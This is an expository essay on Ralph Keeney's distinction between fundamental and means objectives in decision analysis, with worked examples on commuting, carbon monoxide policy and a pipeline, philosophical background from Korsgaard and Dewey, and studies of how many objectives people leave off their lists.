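# Fundamental and means objectives in value-focused decision analysis

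## Decision analysis and the place of objectives in it

Decision analysis helps people choose between courses of action when they care about several things and cannot be sure what will follow. The decision maker, usually with an analyst's help, sets out the options, the possible consequences of each, how likely those consequences are and how much she would like or dislike them. A calculation then ranks the options. To clarify what should go into that calculation, Ralph Keeney, one of the founders of the branch that deals with multiple objectives, distinguished fundamental objectives from means objectives. Fundamental objectives matter for their own sake in the decision at hand, whereas means objectives matter only because achieving them helps to achieve something else. A city government, for example, may want lower exhaust emissions only because it expects fewer people to fall ill. An analysis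 that treats lower emissions as the fundamental objective can recommend the wrong policy.

Decision analysis ranks options by expected utility, which is the average of the utilities of an option's possible consequences, weighted by their probabilities. The idea is older than the discipline. In 1738 Daniel Bernoulli noticed that people who buy insurance are not maximizing their expected wealth, and he proposed that they weigh the utility of money instead. In 1947 John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern supplied axioms and showed that anyone whose preferences among gambles satisfy them should choose the option with the highest expected utility. Leonard Savage extended the result in 1954 to cases where the decision maker has to supply her own probabilities. Maurice Allais, who did not find the axioms compelling, constructed a choice in which many people, including Savage, violated the theory.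 Savage reconsidered his choice and kept the theory.

Ronald Howard of Stanford named the applied discipline of decision analysis in 1966. Smith and von Winterfeldt (2004), in *Decision Analysis in Management Science*, class it as mainly prescriptive, meaning that practitioners judge a model by whether it helps people make better decisions. In their account, the discipline takes its standard of rational choice from theory and its warnings about human judgement from psychology.

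### One decision in the field's terms

*Multiattribute Utility Analysis* (Keeney, 1975) divides a decision analysis into four steps: structuring the problem, quantifying the uncertainties, quantifying the decision maker's preferences, and evaluating the alternatives. Suppose a woman must decide how to commute to a new job across town.

Her *alternatives* are the courses of action open to her, here driving and taking the train. Her *values* are the principles she uses to judge how desirable any alternative or consequence is, and here she cares about her time and her money. An *objective* states a value as something to achieve, using a verb and an object, such as "minimize travel time" or "minimize cost". Each objective needs an *attribute*, a scale that measures how far she has achieved it. Here the attributes could be minutes per trip and dollars per day. She can then describe any consequence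 as a short list of numbers, such as (50 minutes, $8).

The train takes 50 minutes and costs $8. Driving costs $7 and takes 30 minutes on a clear road, but 80 minutes in a jam, and she puts the chance of a jam at 30%.

A *utility function* represents her preferences by assigning a number to every consequence. She prefers one consequence to another exactly when its number is higher, and when the consequences are uncertain, she should choose the option with the highest average utility, weighted by probability. To build the part for time, the analyst gives 30 minutes a utility of 1 and 80 minutes a utility of 0. He then asks what chance of the 30-minute trip would make a gamble between 30 and 80 minutes as good to her as a certain trip of 50 minutes. She answers 0.8, so 50 minutes has a utility of 0.8. A straight line between the utilities of 30 and 80 minutes would have given 0.6, and the higher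 figure reflects how much she dislikes risking the 80-minute trip.

Her answer depends somewhat on how the analyst asks. He could instead have fixed the chances and let her vary the length of the certain trip. In theory both methods yield the same utilities, but in experiments by Hershey and colleagues, which Smith and von Winterfeldt review, people generally accepted more risk under this second method. The 0.8 is therefore an estimate with some error.

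For cost she is content with a straight line from 1 at $5 to 0 at $15, which gives the train's $8 a utility of 0.7 and the car's $7 a utility of 0.8. A *value model* is a formula that scores alternatives by how well they achieve the objectives. Hers is a weighted sum:

u = 0.6 × (utility of time) + 0.4 × (utility of cost)

The weights come from a comparison as well. She would be indifferent between a fast but expensive trip (30 minutes, $15) and a gamble that offers a 0.6 chance of the best result on both attributes and otherwise the worst on both. The scores follow:

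Train: 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.7 = 0.76

Driving: 0.6 × (0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 0) + 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.74

The train ranks slightly ahead, although driving is cheaper and, on average, quicker (45 minutes against 50). The last step includes a sensitivity analysis, in which the analyst varies the inputs to see whether the ranking changes. Here the ranking changes if the chance of a jam falls below about 27%, so she would benefit from learning more about the traffic before she buys a season ticket.

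A weighted sum is legitimate only under certain conditions. One attribute is *utility independent* of another if a person's attitude to gambles over the first does not shift with the level of the second; the commuter's feelings about risking a jam, say, are the same whatever the trip costs. Keeney reports that when two attributes are each utility independent of the other, the utility function must take one of two forms. If the weights k₁ and k₂ add up to 1, it is the weighted sum. If they do not, it is a multiplicative form:

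1 + k·u(x₁, x₂) = (1 + k·k₁·u₁(x₁)) × (1 + k·k₂·u₂(x₂))

Here u₁ and u₂ are the utilities on the separate attributes, and the weights determine the constant k. With three or more attributes, the theorem also requires that how much of one attribute a person would give up for some of another not depend on the levels of the rest. Keeney thought both forms were practical for problems with four or more attributes, and often good approximations where the conditions hold only roughly.

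The commuter's weight of 0.4 on cost reflects the importance of the range from $5 to $15. It does not mean that money is 40% of what she cares about. If the range were $5 to $50, the weight would have to be 0.75 to express the same preferences. Keeney (1975), in *Examining Corporate Policy Using Multiattribute Utility Analysis*, describes how a planning committee at Woodward-Clyde Consultants, an American engineering consultancy, made this mistake in 1972 by weighting a dozen attributes without explicitly considering their ranges. The committee also used what Keeney calls a value function, which ranks consequences correctly but whose average is no guide to choices under uncertainty. The term "value model" covers both value functions and utility functions.

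None of this arithmetic tests whether the objectives are the right ones. If the commuter had written "minimize miles driven", the same steps would have produced an equally precise ranking. For his doctoral dissertation, Keeney assessed the preferences of the nurse who ordered blood for the Cambridge Hospital in Massachusetts. He used two attributes, the percentage of requested blood that the hospital did not have in stock and the percentage that went unused within its legal lifetime of 21 days. He judged that the resulting function represented her preferences reasonably well. But presumably nobody wants blood in stock for its own sake. A shortage is bad because it may harm patients, and the function has no term for harm to patients.

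### From measuring preferences to questioning objectives

The founders of the field did ask where a list of objectives should come from. *Preferences for Multi-Attributed Alternatives* (Raiffa, 1969), a RAND Corporation memorandum, described a hierarchical procedure for finding the relevant attributes, with examples from transport in the Northeast Corridor of the United States and from medical treatment. Howard Raiffa was then at Harvard and Keeney at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, and about that time they began a book together. They finished it at the International Institute for Applied Systems Analysis (IIASA) in Austria. Raiffa was the institute's first director and Keeney joined it in 1974, according to the foreword of a volume of workshop papers edited by Bell, Keeney and Raiffa. The manuscript circulated there as *Decision Analysis with Multiple Conflicting Objectives, Preferences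 and Value Tradeoffs* (Raiffa and Keeney, 1975), and the book came out in 1976 as *Decisions with Multiple Objectives*. The usual practice had been to pick one simplified objective, such as monetary return, and maximize it. Keeney and Raiffa showed how a decision maker could work out trade-offs among many objectives that have no common unit.

In the 1975 survey, Keeney called quantifying preferences, the third of his four steps, the weakest link, and wrote that every systematic approach to decisions had to define the problem anyway. Yet much of the effort in his work for Woodward-Clyde in the same years went into asking whether the committee's attributes captured what the firm wanted, and in the paper on that work he already speaks of the corporation's "fundamental objectives." The 1972 list had measured coverage outside the United States by the share of promising foreign centres that the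 firm adequately served. A later committee concluded that the main reasons for going abroad were to soften the effect of a possible American recession and to take advantage of current foreign opportunities. It replaced the earlier measure with foreign business as a percentage of domestic fees, which shows more directly how exposed the firm is to a recession at home.

Another attribute measured formal training, with each professional scoring one point for a bachelor's degree, two for a master's and three for a doctorate. The committee had set 2.25 as the desired average, but on inspection this looked too high, because if a quarter of the staff had only bachelor's degrees, at least half would need doctorates to reach it.

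*Value-Focused Thinking* (Keeney, 1992) made this questioning of objectives the centre of the method. A decision frame consists of the decision context, which is the set of alternatives open to the decision maker, and the fundamental objectives, which determine which consequences are important enough to drive the choice. The two should match, so that the context for an objective includes everything the decision maker could do about it.

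Keeney argues that when a problem arises, people usually list the alternatives that come to mind and only then ask what they want from a solution. In *Creativity in Decision Making with Value-Focused Thinking* (MIT Sloan Management Review), he calls this habit alternative-focused thinking and describes it as reactive and backward. Alternatives matter only as means to achieve values, so the values should come first. Keeney (2021) adds that people often stop searching at the first alternative that would solve the problem.

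One of his examples is air pollution standards. The people who draw up alternative standards have usually thought in parts per million of various pollutants. If they had asked the people affected what they cared about, they would have heard about health, visibility and jobs, and could have compared the standards by their effects on each.

The commuter made the same mistake when she began with "car or train?". If she had begun with "minimize travel time" and "minimize cost", she might have thought of driving at six in the morning, before the jams form. That drive reliably takes thirty minutes and costs $7, which scores 0.92 in her value model, far above either original alternative. If she hates getting up at five, considering this alternative has revealed an objective missing from her list, and the 0.92 is wrong. Keeney allows for this, since he thinks it useful to go back and forth between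 values and alternatives as long as values come first. He also expects that starting from values will help people find decisions that nobody has forced on them, which he calls decision opportunities. For example, the commuter could ask her employer to let her work from home one day a week before any problem obliges her to.

It is harder to establish how much better people decide this way. Bond, Carlson and Keeney (2008) cite research by Nutt, which found that firms often weigh too few criteria and decide better with a wider set. That supports Keeney's claim that people neglect their objectives. It is less direct evidence for his advice to identify objectives before listing options, because a firm could also arrive at a wide set of criteria after listing its options.

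Designers of AI systems also have to state an objective first. A system that learns by trial and error receives a reward function, a rule that gives its actions a numerical score, and it learns to act in ways that raise its expected total score. Stuart Russell (2022), in *If We Succeed*, describes a "standard model" of AI in which people define a fixed, known objective and machines are designed to optimize it. These designers therefore also face the question of whether the objective they define is an end or only a means.

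## What makes an objective fundamental or a means

Whether an objective is an end or only a means depends partly on the decision being made. In *Generating Objectives*, Bond, Carlson and Keeney (2008) call an objective fundamental if it is an end in itself "for the situation at hand". An objective that helps to achieve others can still be fundamental if the decision maker would care about it even if it didn't help.

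People use fundamental objectives to compare alternatives and means objectives to help them think of alternatives. The commuter who weighed the car against the train might have written down "avoid traffic jams". If jams matter to her only because they make her trip longer, this objective doesn't belong in her value model, because the model already scores her time. But it could well have led her to think of driving at six in the morning.

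### Four objectives for one pollutant

In *Value-Focused Thinking*, Keeney shows how an objective's classification changes with the decision context, using the example of the United States Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) managing carbon monoxide. This gas forms when fuel burns incompletely, and the National Academies' *Sources and Effects of Carbon Monoxide Emissions* identifies vehicles as its largest human source in the United States. Carbon monoxide reduces how much oxygen the blood can carry. At the concentrations typical of polluted air, it can cause headaches, impair reactions and raise the risk of chest pain in people with heart disease.

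The agency might want to minimize emissions of the gas, its concentration in the air, people's exposure to it, or its effects on their health. Keeney holds that each wider objective calls for a wider decision context, because the agency has more ways to protect health than to cut emissions.

If the agency wants to minimize emissions, its alternatives are ways to reduce the amount of gas engines release, such as catalytic converters, exhaust inspections, cleaner fuel or less driving.

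Once the objective is to minimize concentrations, the agency can also consider where and when vehicles emit the gas. It could divert through traffic to open roads where the wind disperses the exhaust, or spread out the rush hour so that less gas builds up in still morning air. These measures can lower concentrations even if total emissions stay the same.

People's exposure to pollution depends on where they are as well as on how dirty the air is. Planners could reduce exposure without making the air above the road any cleaner by moving bus stops and footpaths back from the kerb, keeping new schools away from busy junctions, or putting the air intakes of office buildings on the side facing away from the road.

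Health effects also depend on who breathes the gas and what happens to them afterwards. The agency could warn heart patients to stay indoors on high-pollution days, or help doctors recognize carbon monoxide poisoning in a patient who complains only of a headache. It could still use all the earlier measures, since cutting emissions is one way to protect health.

An example with invented figures shows how much can depend on the choice of objective. Suppose 50,000 people spend their days in a city centre where the air contains 10 parts per million (ppm) of carbon monoxide. A thousand of them have heart disease, and the gas causes a total of 200 attacks of chest pain a year among these patients. The number of attacks is proportional to how much of the gas they breathe. The agency can afford one of four programmes, the last of which halves the heart patients' exposure.

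| Programme | Emissions (tonnes a day) | Concentration in the centre (ppm) | Exposure (people × ppm) | Attacks of chest pain a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 10 | 500,000 | 200 |
| Stricter exhaust inspections | 90 | 9 | 450,000 | 180 |
| Through traffic moved to a windy ring road | 100 | 8 | 400,000 | 160 |
| Bus stops and footpaths moved back from the kerb | 100 | 10 | 350,000 | 140 |
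| Warnings to heart patients on bad days | 100 | 10 | 495,000 | 100 |

Each objective favours a different programme. An agency that wanted only lower emissions would choose the inspections, which prevent the fewest attacks, and would see no merit in the other three programmes. The last column also leaves out some health effects, such as headaches. The warnings don't reduce headaches for the other 49,000 people, so an agency that counted headaches too might prefer to move the bus stops.

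For Keeney, "minimize emissions" can be the fundamental objective in a decision about emission controls and a means objective in a decision about public health. He therefore finds it natural to nest one decision frame inside another.

### How broad an objective should be

*Value-Focused Thinking* lists nine desirable properties of fundamental objectives. Two of them govern how broad an objective should be. An objective is *essential* if the alternatives under consideration affect it. It is *controllable* if everything the decision maker could do to influence it lies within the decision context. In symbols, let A be the set of alternatives in the decision context, and let T be the set of all actions open to the decision maker that would affect the objective:

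Essential: A ⊆ T (every alternative in the context affects the objective)

Controllable: T ⊆ A (every action that affects the objective is in the context)

If an objective meets both requirements, A and T are the same set. Broadening an objective enlarges T, which makes it easier for the objective to be essential but harder for it to be controllable. If the context contains all four carbon monoxide programmes, "minimize emissions" is controllable but not essential, since three of the programmes leave emissions unchanged. If the context contains only exhaust inspections and catalytic converters, "minimize health effects" is essential but not controllable, because the agency has left out the ring road, the bus stops and the warnings, which also affect health.

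Keeney illustrates the upper end of the scale with the choice of what to eat for dinner. A person's quality of life is an essential objective because dinner affects it, but it is not controllable because most of what she can do about it has nothing to do with dinner. At the lower end, keeping the pasta from overcooking is controllable but not essential, since it doesn't apply to soup or a restaurant meal. Objectives of about the right breadth would be to enjoy the meal, eat healthily tonight and keep the cost down.

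Taken literally, the controllability criterion would rule out "minimize cost" for almost any organization, because nearly everything an organization does affects its budget. A narrower wording, such as "minimize the cost of the carbon monoxide programme", meets the criterion.

Sometimes the decision maker cannot widen the context, usually because she lacks the authority. She then has to accept an objective that is either inessential or uncontrollable. An inessential objective can make her rank the alternatives wrongly, as emissions did in the table. With an uncontrollable one, she can still rank the alternatives she has if she can forecast their effects on it, but she will overlook actions outside the context. Keeney, Sarin and Winkler (1984) studied the real problem in *Analysis of Alternative National Ambient Carbon Monoxide Standards*. The alternatives were different limits on the gas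 in outdoor air, but they estimated how each limit would affect people's health. This required them to combine data and expert judgement about concentrations, exposure, the body's responses and the relation between dose and harm. The broader objective made forecasting harder, and nobody could forecast the effect of soup on a person's quality of life in the same way.

This is also why the search for ends stops before every decision becomes one about human happiness. If someone keeps widening the decision context, it eventually covers all the decisions of a person or an organization. Keeney calls the ends at that level *strategic objectives*. For the EPA, one might be to protect the health of the American public. People rarely make decisions at this level, because hardly any single choice covers everything they could do. But strategic objectives help them set consistent fundamental objectives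 for the narrower decisions they face.

An objective can therefore be a candidate for a fundamental objective because it supports a strategic one, even if it would not matter otherwise. Sometimes it supports the strategic objective by being part of it. *Value and Valuation*, an encyclopedia article, gives the example of hearing enjoyable music, which may be good for its own sake and also part of a good evening. Enjoying tonight's dinner is part of a good life in the same way, and it would be odd to call it merely a means to one.

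### Different people facing the same decision

People facing the same alternatives may also classify the same objective differently. Bond and colleagues point out that some people take courses only because a qualification improves their chances of a pay rise, so for them "increase my knowledge" is a means to "increase my salary". For others, who take satisfaction in knowing a subject, it is a fundamental objective. An analyst cannot tell which it is from the wording, so Bond and colleagues did not try to classify the objectives they asked business students to list for choosing a degree programme or an internship.

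Comparing options that pay the same can show whether learning is a fundamental objective or only a means to higher pay. Suppose an employer gives the same rise for either of two certificates, and the courses cost the same and take the same number of hours, but one teaches much more. Someone who wants only the rise has no reason to prefer that course. Someone who also values the knowledge for its own sake has two fundamental objectives, so they would prefer it and might accept a slightly smaller rise to learn more.

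### A test for a single objective

The two courses suggest a general test. An objective is a means if the decision maker does not care how far it is achieved when every other consequence of the decision is held fixed. Where the consequences are uncertain, their probabilities must be held fixed too.

A factory requires workers to padlock a machine's power switch before they reach inside, and its manager wants compliance to rise from 80% to 95%. To apply the test, she has to imagine machines that cannot start by accident, so that the padlock does not affect anyone's safety, and assume that inspectors and workers would not mind its absence. Most managers would then lose interest in the rule, so complying with it is a means of preventing injuries. Imagining a year in which workers ignored the rule and happened to escape injury would not work as a test, because they would still have run a higher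 risk.

Money can be a fundamental objective or a means, depending on the decision. An extra $10,000 that a person could never spend, give away, rely on in an emergency or show to anyone would be worth nothing to most people. Yet "minimize cost" was a sensible fundamental objective for the commuter choosing between the car and the train. She will decide later what to do with any money she saves, and she can hardly trace those uses while making this choice. With the other consequences of the choice held fixed, chiefly her travel time, she still prefers paying $7 to paying $8. In a decision about how much to work and how to live, money is a means because how to spend it is part of the choice.

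Emissions fail the test even when the only alternatives are emission controls, because the agency's choice affects illness without any further decision by the agency. This makes the test stricter than Keeney's nested frames. An office that handles only emission controls may treat "minimize emissions" as its end, but only because someone with a wider view judged that lower emissions would protect health and assigned it that objective.

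An objective can be both fundamental and a means. Suppose a town council must choose a site for a landfill. Public hearings may bring up facts the council has missed and make a lawsuit less likely. But many councillors would think the council should listen to residents even if the site, the costs and the public reaction would be the same either way. For them, a fair process is a fundamental objective as well as a means to other objectives.

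The test can also separate the two roles. Suppose the council would ordinarily pay up to $100,000 for hearings, but only $20,000 if the hearings could not change anything else. The $20,000 is what the fair process is worth to the council as an end. The remaining $80,000 reflects better information and fewer lawsuits. If those benefits are scored separately in a value model, they should not be counted again in the score for hearings.

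The test's reliability depends on how well a person can imagine the hypothetical case. She may still care about a procedure out of habit, or because she cannot quite believe that it makes no difference to safety. The test also cannot establish what she ought to care about, only what she does care about.

### Ends and intrinsic value

Philosophers since antiquity have similarly distinguished what is good for its own sake from what is good for the sake of something else. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intrinsic vs. Extrinsic Value* (2002) illustrates this with a chain of reasons. Helping people in need is good because satisfying their needs is good. That may be good because it brings them pleasure, and the chain must eventually reach something that is simply good. In Keeney's method, the chain can stop much earlier, at the limits of the decision. Keeney also records what decision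 makers want, whereas many philosophers hold that intrinsically good things are those that people have moral reason to value. A cruel person could have someone's suffering as a fundamental objective in Keeney's sense, but it would have no intrinsic value in the philosophers' sense.

The word "intrinsic" has also caused confusion. In *Two Distinctions in Goodness* (1983), Christine Korsgaard argued that philosophers had conflated two contrasts. One is between ends, or final goods, and means, or instrumental goods. The other is between intrinsic goodness, which a thing has in itself, and extrinsic goodness, which depends on its relations to other things. As Langton (2007) summarizes it, Korsgaard's complaint is that this conflation got moral philosophy into a mess.

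Keeney's distinction between fundamental and means objectives matches only the contrast between ends and means. The philosopher Shelly Kagan suggests that the pen Abraham Lincoln used to sign the Emancipation Proclamation may be good for its own sake, even though its value comes from its history. A museum director could therefore have "preserve the pen" as a fundamental objective without thinking that the pen's physical properties make it valuable.

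The test above differs from one that the philosopher G. E. Moore proposed in 1903. Moore asked which things we would judge good if they existed in complete isolation. Lincoln's pen would then have no history and be just a pen. The test above holds everything else fixed, including the pen's history, so the director can still say that she cares about the pen.

A harder case is Korsgaard's example of gorgeously enamelled frying pans, which people value for their own sakes, but only if the pans are useful. Suppose a cook has two pans that fry equally well. She prefers the enamelled one, so "have a beautiful pan" passes the test. If neither pan could fry anything, she might not care which she had. Her answer thus depends on the level at which she holds the other consequences fixed, so the test is worth repeating at more than one level. Utility independence rules out a similar dependence between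 attributes. Keeney usually takes violations of his independence assumptions to mean that the decision maker has overlooked a fundamental objective or listed a means as fundamental. The cook's fundamental objective may be to enjoy cooking, and the pan contributes to that by frying well and by looking good.

### Dewey's objection

The American philosopher John Dewey doubted that anyone could settle on ends first and look for means afterwards. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dewey's Moral Philosophy*, he argued in *Theory of Valuation*, among other works, that people cannot judge what an end is worth until they know what reaching it requires and what will follow. For example, a woman with poor balance is walking to a lake when she comes to a deep ditch, and the only log that would span it is narrow at one end. She may also notice a hungry-looking bear on the far side.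 On reflection, the lake seems less attractive. Dewey thought it irrational to treat reaching the lake as a fixed end before she had considered these obstacles.

In an essay reprinted in 1964, Dewey added that an end in view, the idea of the result a person has in mind as she acts, is itself a means. It directs what she does, as a plan directs the building of a house. He also thought that people's conduct shows their ends better than their words do. McDonald quotes his remark that the care a person devotes to the means measures how much she values the end.

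Decision analysis can describe the walker without supposing that her end has changed. Besides reaching the lake, she wants to avoid injury. Say that a day at the lake is worth 10 to her, a serious injury −200 and staying at home 0. If the log gives her one chance in ten of a serious fall, and a fall would end the trip, crossing is worth

0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 200 = −11

and she should stay on her own side. The day at the lake is still worth 10. She has learned what it would cost in terms of another objective that she had all along. If the ditch reminded her of an objective missing from her list, she would add it and start again, which Keeney's method allows.

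Another of Dewey's examples is harder to accommodate. A man who usually buys cheap, durable suits needs one for job interviews. Dewey denied that the man could simply apply his usual priorities, because he has to decide how much style matters in this choice. An analyst following Keeney would reply that style is here largely a means to getting the job, which the man's fundamental objectives should include. The man would then have reason to buy a stylish suit because it improves his chances, and his basic preferences would not have changed. But he also expects that a better salary will make him care more about style than he does now. Keeney's definition doesn't specify whether he should choose by the preferences an analyst would elicit today or by the ones he expects to have. Dewey held that deliberation itself can transform what people prize.

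Some of Dewey's critics objected that he needed fixed ends. They argued that if people judge everything by its consequences, and those by further consequences, only an ultimate end can stop the regress. Dewey conceded that deliberation always takes some likings for granted, but he thought people could appraise those likings on another occasion. A later philosopher, Monroe Beardsley, went further and denied that anything has intrinsic value. Keeney's method requires only that the decision maker care about something when she makes the decision, which Dewey allowed, so it does not depend on whether Beardsley was right.

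Pragmatists such as Dewey argue that what is an end in one context is a means in another. Keeney meets much of this objection by defining ends relative to a decision. He and Dewey differ more over strategic objectives. Keeney advises people to revisit these periodically but expects them to change only rarely. Dewey saw every value judgement as a hypothesis that people should be ready to revise whenever they act on it and dislike the results.

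## Tracing means back to ends

People usually come to a decision with hopes, worries, rules they feel bound to follow and options they already half favour, and they have rarely sorted these into means and ends. In Keeney's procedure, the decision maker first writes down everything she can think of that matters to her in the decision. She then asks why each item matters and follows the answers from means to ends.

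### Making the list

Keeney explains the procedure in a column for oil and gas engineers, also titled *Value-Focused Thinking*. In his example, a company wants a pipeline to carry oil. Its managers begin with a wish list of everything they hope the decision will achieve. People often think they have finished the list within fifteen minutes, but Keeney tells them they haven't and challenges them to double its length.

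Managers who run out of ideas can use prompts. *Structuring Decisions* (van Dorp and Mazzuchi, 2006), lecture notes on Robert Clemen and Terence Reilly's textbook *Making Hard Decisions*, lists eight that Keeney published in 1994. For instance, the managers could describe a perfect route and a terrible one and say what makes them so, ask what would worry a competitor, or take a limit they have accepted and ask what it protects.

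When several people have a stake in the decision, Keeney wants each of them to make a list alone before they compare lists. In a group discussion, people tend to anchor on one another's ideas, and the resulting list is narrower.

An analyst can also work from the top down or from the bottom up. *Techniques for Generating/Eliciting a Hierarchy or Network of Objectives*, a blog post, credits this distinction to a 1986 article by Buede. A top-down analyst starts with the overall objective and divides it, while a bottom-up analyst asks how the available alternatives differ and groups the differences into objectives. Asking only about differences misses anything on which the alternatives are equally bad, such as the risk to an aquifer that every proposed route crosses.

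The managers then rewrite each item as a verb and an object. Keeney turns "water quality of an aquifer" into "avoid pollution of the aquifer". Choosing the verb can expose a disagreement. Two managers may both write "local jobs", one because he wants to provide work in the region and the other because he fears the pipeline will draw workers away from the farms. Rewriting also loosens constraints. Suppose one item is a rule that the pipe must stay two kilometres from the aquifer. If the managers ask what the rule is for, they arrive at the same objective of avoiding pollution, which a double-walled pipe might achieve at one kilometre.

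### Four questions and two structures

The decision maker can sort most objectives by asking of each, "Why is that important?" If the answer is another objective that the first one helps to achieve, the first is a means, and she asks the same question about the new one. She stops when she can only answer that the objective is important in itself, or when the answer falls outside the decision context. Then she asks how she could achieve each end she has reached, which often leads to means she hadn't listed.

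Clemen and Reilly use four questions in all. van Dorp and Mazzuchi arrange them by the direction in which the answers lead.

| Question | Direction of the answer | Structure it builds |
|---|---|---|
| Why is that important? | From a means towards an end | Means-ends network |
| How could you achieve this? | From an end back to a means | Means-ends network |
| Of what more general objective is this an aspect? | From a part up to the whole | Fundamental-objectives hierarchy |
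| What do you mean by that? | From the whole down to its parts | Fundamental-objectives hierarchy |

The *fundamental-objectives hierarchy* is a tree in which the lower objectives are the parts of a higher one. The *means-ends network* is a diagram whose arrows show which objectives help achieve which others. The lecture notes give both for road safety. In the hierarchy, "maximize safety" divides into minimizing deaths, serious injuries and minor injuries, and each of these divides into adults and children. The network for the same objective includes enforcing traffic laws, maintaining vehicles properly, educating the public and reducing drink-driving.

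The question "Why is that important?" cannot separate the two structures by itself. If an analyst asks why it is important to reduce deaths among children in car accidents, a parent may answer that it is important to reduce deaths in car accidents. The children's deaths are some of those deaths, so reducing them is part of the broader objective rather than a means to it, even though the answer sounds like a step from a means to an end. Keeney therefore has people ask why they care about an item, what they mean by it, and whether it is part of something more general.

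We can tell the two relations apart by imagining that only the lower objective improves. If fewer children die and everyone else fares as before, safety has improved by definition. If more people take a road safety course and nothing else changes, safety hasn't improved, because the course helps only if it changes how they drive. So a link in the hierarchy shows what somebody means by an objective, whereas an arrow in the network is a claim about cause and effect that may be false.

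This also affects who should answer. Only the decision maker can say what she means by safety, but an analyst would do better to ask a road-safety researcher whether driving courses prevent accidents. The diagrams also differ in shape, because one means can serve several ends, so arrows in the network may branch and meet again. In a hierarchy, each objective should sit under a single parent so that an analyst can add up the parts without counting anything twice.

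The distinction is older than Keeney's 1992 book. According to *Techniques for Generating/Eliciting a Hierarchy or Network of Objectives*, Manheim and Hall proposed in 1967 that planners list all their goals for a project, even if the list is messy, and then work out how the goals are related. Two of their four relations were specification, where one goal spells out a vaguer one in more detail, and means-end, where one goal is a way to accomplish another.

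### The pipeline, from procedures to deaths and dollars

Suppose one of the pipeline managers has listed "follow authorized safety procedures". In Keeney's chain, following them matters because it leads to sound construction, which matters because a well-built line has fewer accidents once the oil is flowing. Accidents matter because they can kill people, damage the environment and put the line out of service.

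| Objective | What it helps to achieve |
|---|---|
| Follow authorized safety procedures | Ensure quality construction |
| Ensure quality construction | Minimize accidents in operation |
| Minimize accidents in operation | Minimize loss of life; avoid environmental damage; maximize uptime |
| Maximize uptime | Minimize repair costs; maximize revenue |

He counts loss of life, environmental damage, costs and revenue among the fundamental objectives for the decision. The company's owners presumably want the revenue for what it will buy, but choosing a pipeline does not determine how they will spend it, so the questions stop at revenue.

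The example also shows how easily a means can be mistaken for an end. When Keeney first lists the high-level values for a pipeline, he includes accidents alongside costs, health and safety, and effects on the environment. When the managers ask why accidents matter, they find that everything bad about an accident falls under one of the other headings. Few of them would mind an accident that hurt nobody, spilled nothing and cost nothing, unless it made another accident more likely.

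Each question may have more than one answer, however. Safety procedures protect the people who build the line and also improve the line itself, so the network needs another arrow directly from the procedures to loss of life. An analyst would find this arrow by asking whether there is any other reason to follow the procedures.

Keeney also treats uptime as a means to lower repair costs, which is open to doubt. If the company pays its crews overtime to reopen a damaged line sooner, both uptime and the repair bill rise. It seems more natural to treat fewer accidents as a means to both more uptime and lower repair costs, and to draw the arrow to repair costs from accidents. Perhaps Keeney was thinking of the expense of stopping and restarting a line. The managers could ask their engineers whether more uptime lowers repair costs.

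Next the managers work back from the ends. To avoid environmental damage, they could prevent accidents, but they could also route the line away from the aquifer, fit valves that close when the pressure drops, or keep a clean-up crew nearby. Managers who had only worked upwards from safety procedures would not have thought of the crew, because it would not prevent accidents. In *Value-Focused Thinking*, Keeney advises including only means that the decision maker realistically controls, so the network should leave out "minimize earthquakes" even though earthquakes break pipelines.

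For the hierarchy, the managers ask what they mean by each end. Keeney's breakdown of the values, with costs and revenue grouped together, gives something like this:

- Protect health and safety: avoid deaths, injuries and illnesses, among workers and the public, during construction and in operation.
- Avoid environmental damage: protect water quality, and protect plants, animals and their habitats.
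- Do well financially: minimize costs and maximize revenue.
- Benefit local communities: provide jobs in particular regions and minimize disruption.

The health branch has twelve parts, one for each combination of three kinds of harm, two groups of people and two periods. "Minimize loss of life" covers only four of them, so the managers can now see that they left injuries and illnesses out of the network. They also left out the communities. It is worth building both structures because building one often exposes gaps in the other. But only the hierarchy supplies objectives for the value model, and it does not include safety procedures, construction quality, accidents or uptime.

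### What a finished set should look like

Besides being essential and controllable, a set of fundamental objectives should be complete, nonredundant, concise, measurable, operational, decomposable and understandable, according to *Value-Focused Thinking*.

A set of objectives is complete if it covers every consequence that matters to the decision, nonredundant if it counts no consequence twice, and concise if it has no more objectives than the analysis needs. The objectives are measurable if the managers can say how far each route achieves them, and operational if the managers can get the information they need with reasonable time and effort. They are decomposable if the managers can judge the routes on one objective without knowing how the routes do on the others. The set is understandable if the company could explain it at a public meeting.

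No set is likely to have all nine properties in full. Splitting health into twelve parts makes the managers less likely to forget one, but few people could give sensible weights to twelve kinds of harm. The managers might therefore combine the parts or drop those that no route affects much. Bond, Carlson and Keeney (2010), in *Improving the Generation of Decision Objectives*, describe a hypothetical decision with 30 objectives. Nineteen help the decision maker to create alternatives and twelve are relevant to stakeholders' concerns, but only five go into the formal analysis. They add that an analyst can sometimes leave out even a fundamental objective if it is relatively unimportant or its implications are obvious without calculation.

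Tracing helps identify redundancy, since it shows when one item on the list matters only because of another. It helps less with completeness, because the questions need a starting point. The managers found the clean-up crew by starting from environmental damage. If nobody had listed environmental damage or anything connected with it, the managers could not have reached it by asking why.

### How much people leave off the list

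In three 2008 studies, Bond and colleagues measured the gaps in people's lists of objectives. In each study, business students listed the objectives that mattered to them in an important decision of their own. They then saw a longer master list and ticked every objective that was relevant to them. Finally, they matched their own objectives to the ones they had ticked. Any ticked objective without a match was one they recognized as relevant but had failed to think of.

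| | Study 1 | Study 2 | Study 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | Full-time MBA students | Weekend executive MBA students | First-year MBA students |
| Decision | Choosing a business school (already made) | Choosing a business school (already made) | Choosing a summer internship (still open) |
| Usable responses | 62 | 70 | 28 |
| Objectives on the master list | 28 | 31 | 29 |
| Relevant objectives they had thought of | 6.0 | 6.6 | 6.8 |
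| Relevant objectives they only recognized | 7.6 | 7.7 | 7.9 |

In all three studies the students had missed slightly more than half. The third group had a week to think, a reminder halfway through and encouragement to consult other people, but did no better than the others.

Students considered many of the missing objectives important. In the first study, 10% of students had not listed the objective they later ranked most important, and 71% had missed at least one of their top five. Students who have just seen which objectives they thought of themselves might rank those too high, so in the second study Bond and colleagues waited about a week before asking for the rankings. The percentages rose to 35% and 79%. The third group rated their objectives from 1 to 9, and gave an average of 7.4 to those they had thought of and 6.8 to those they had only recognized.

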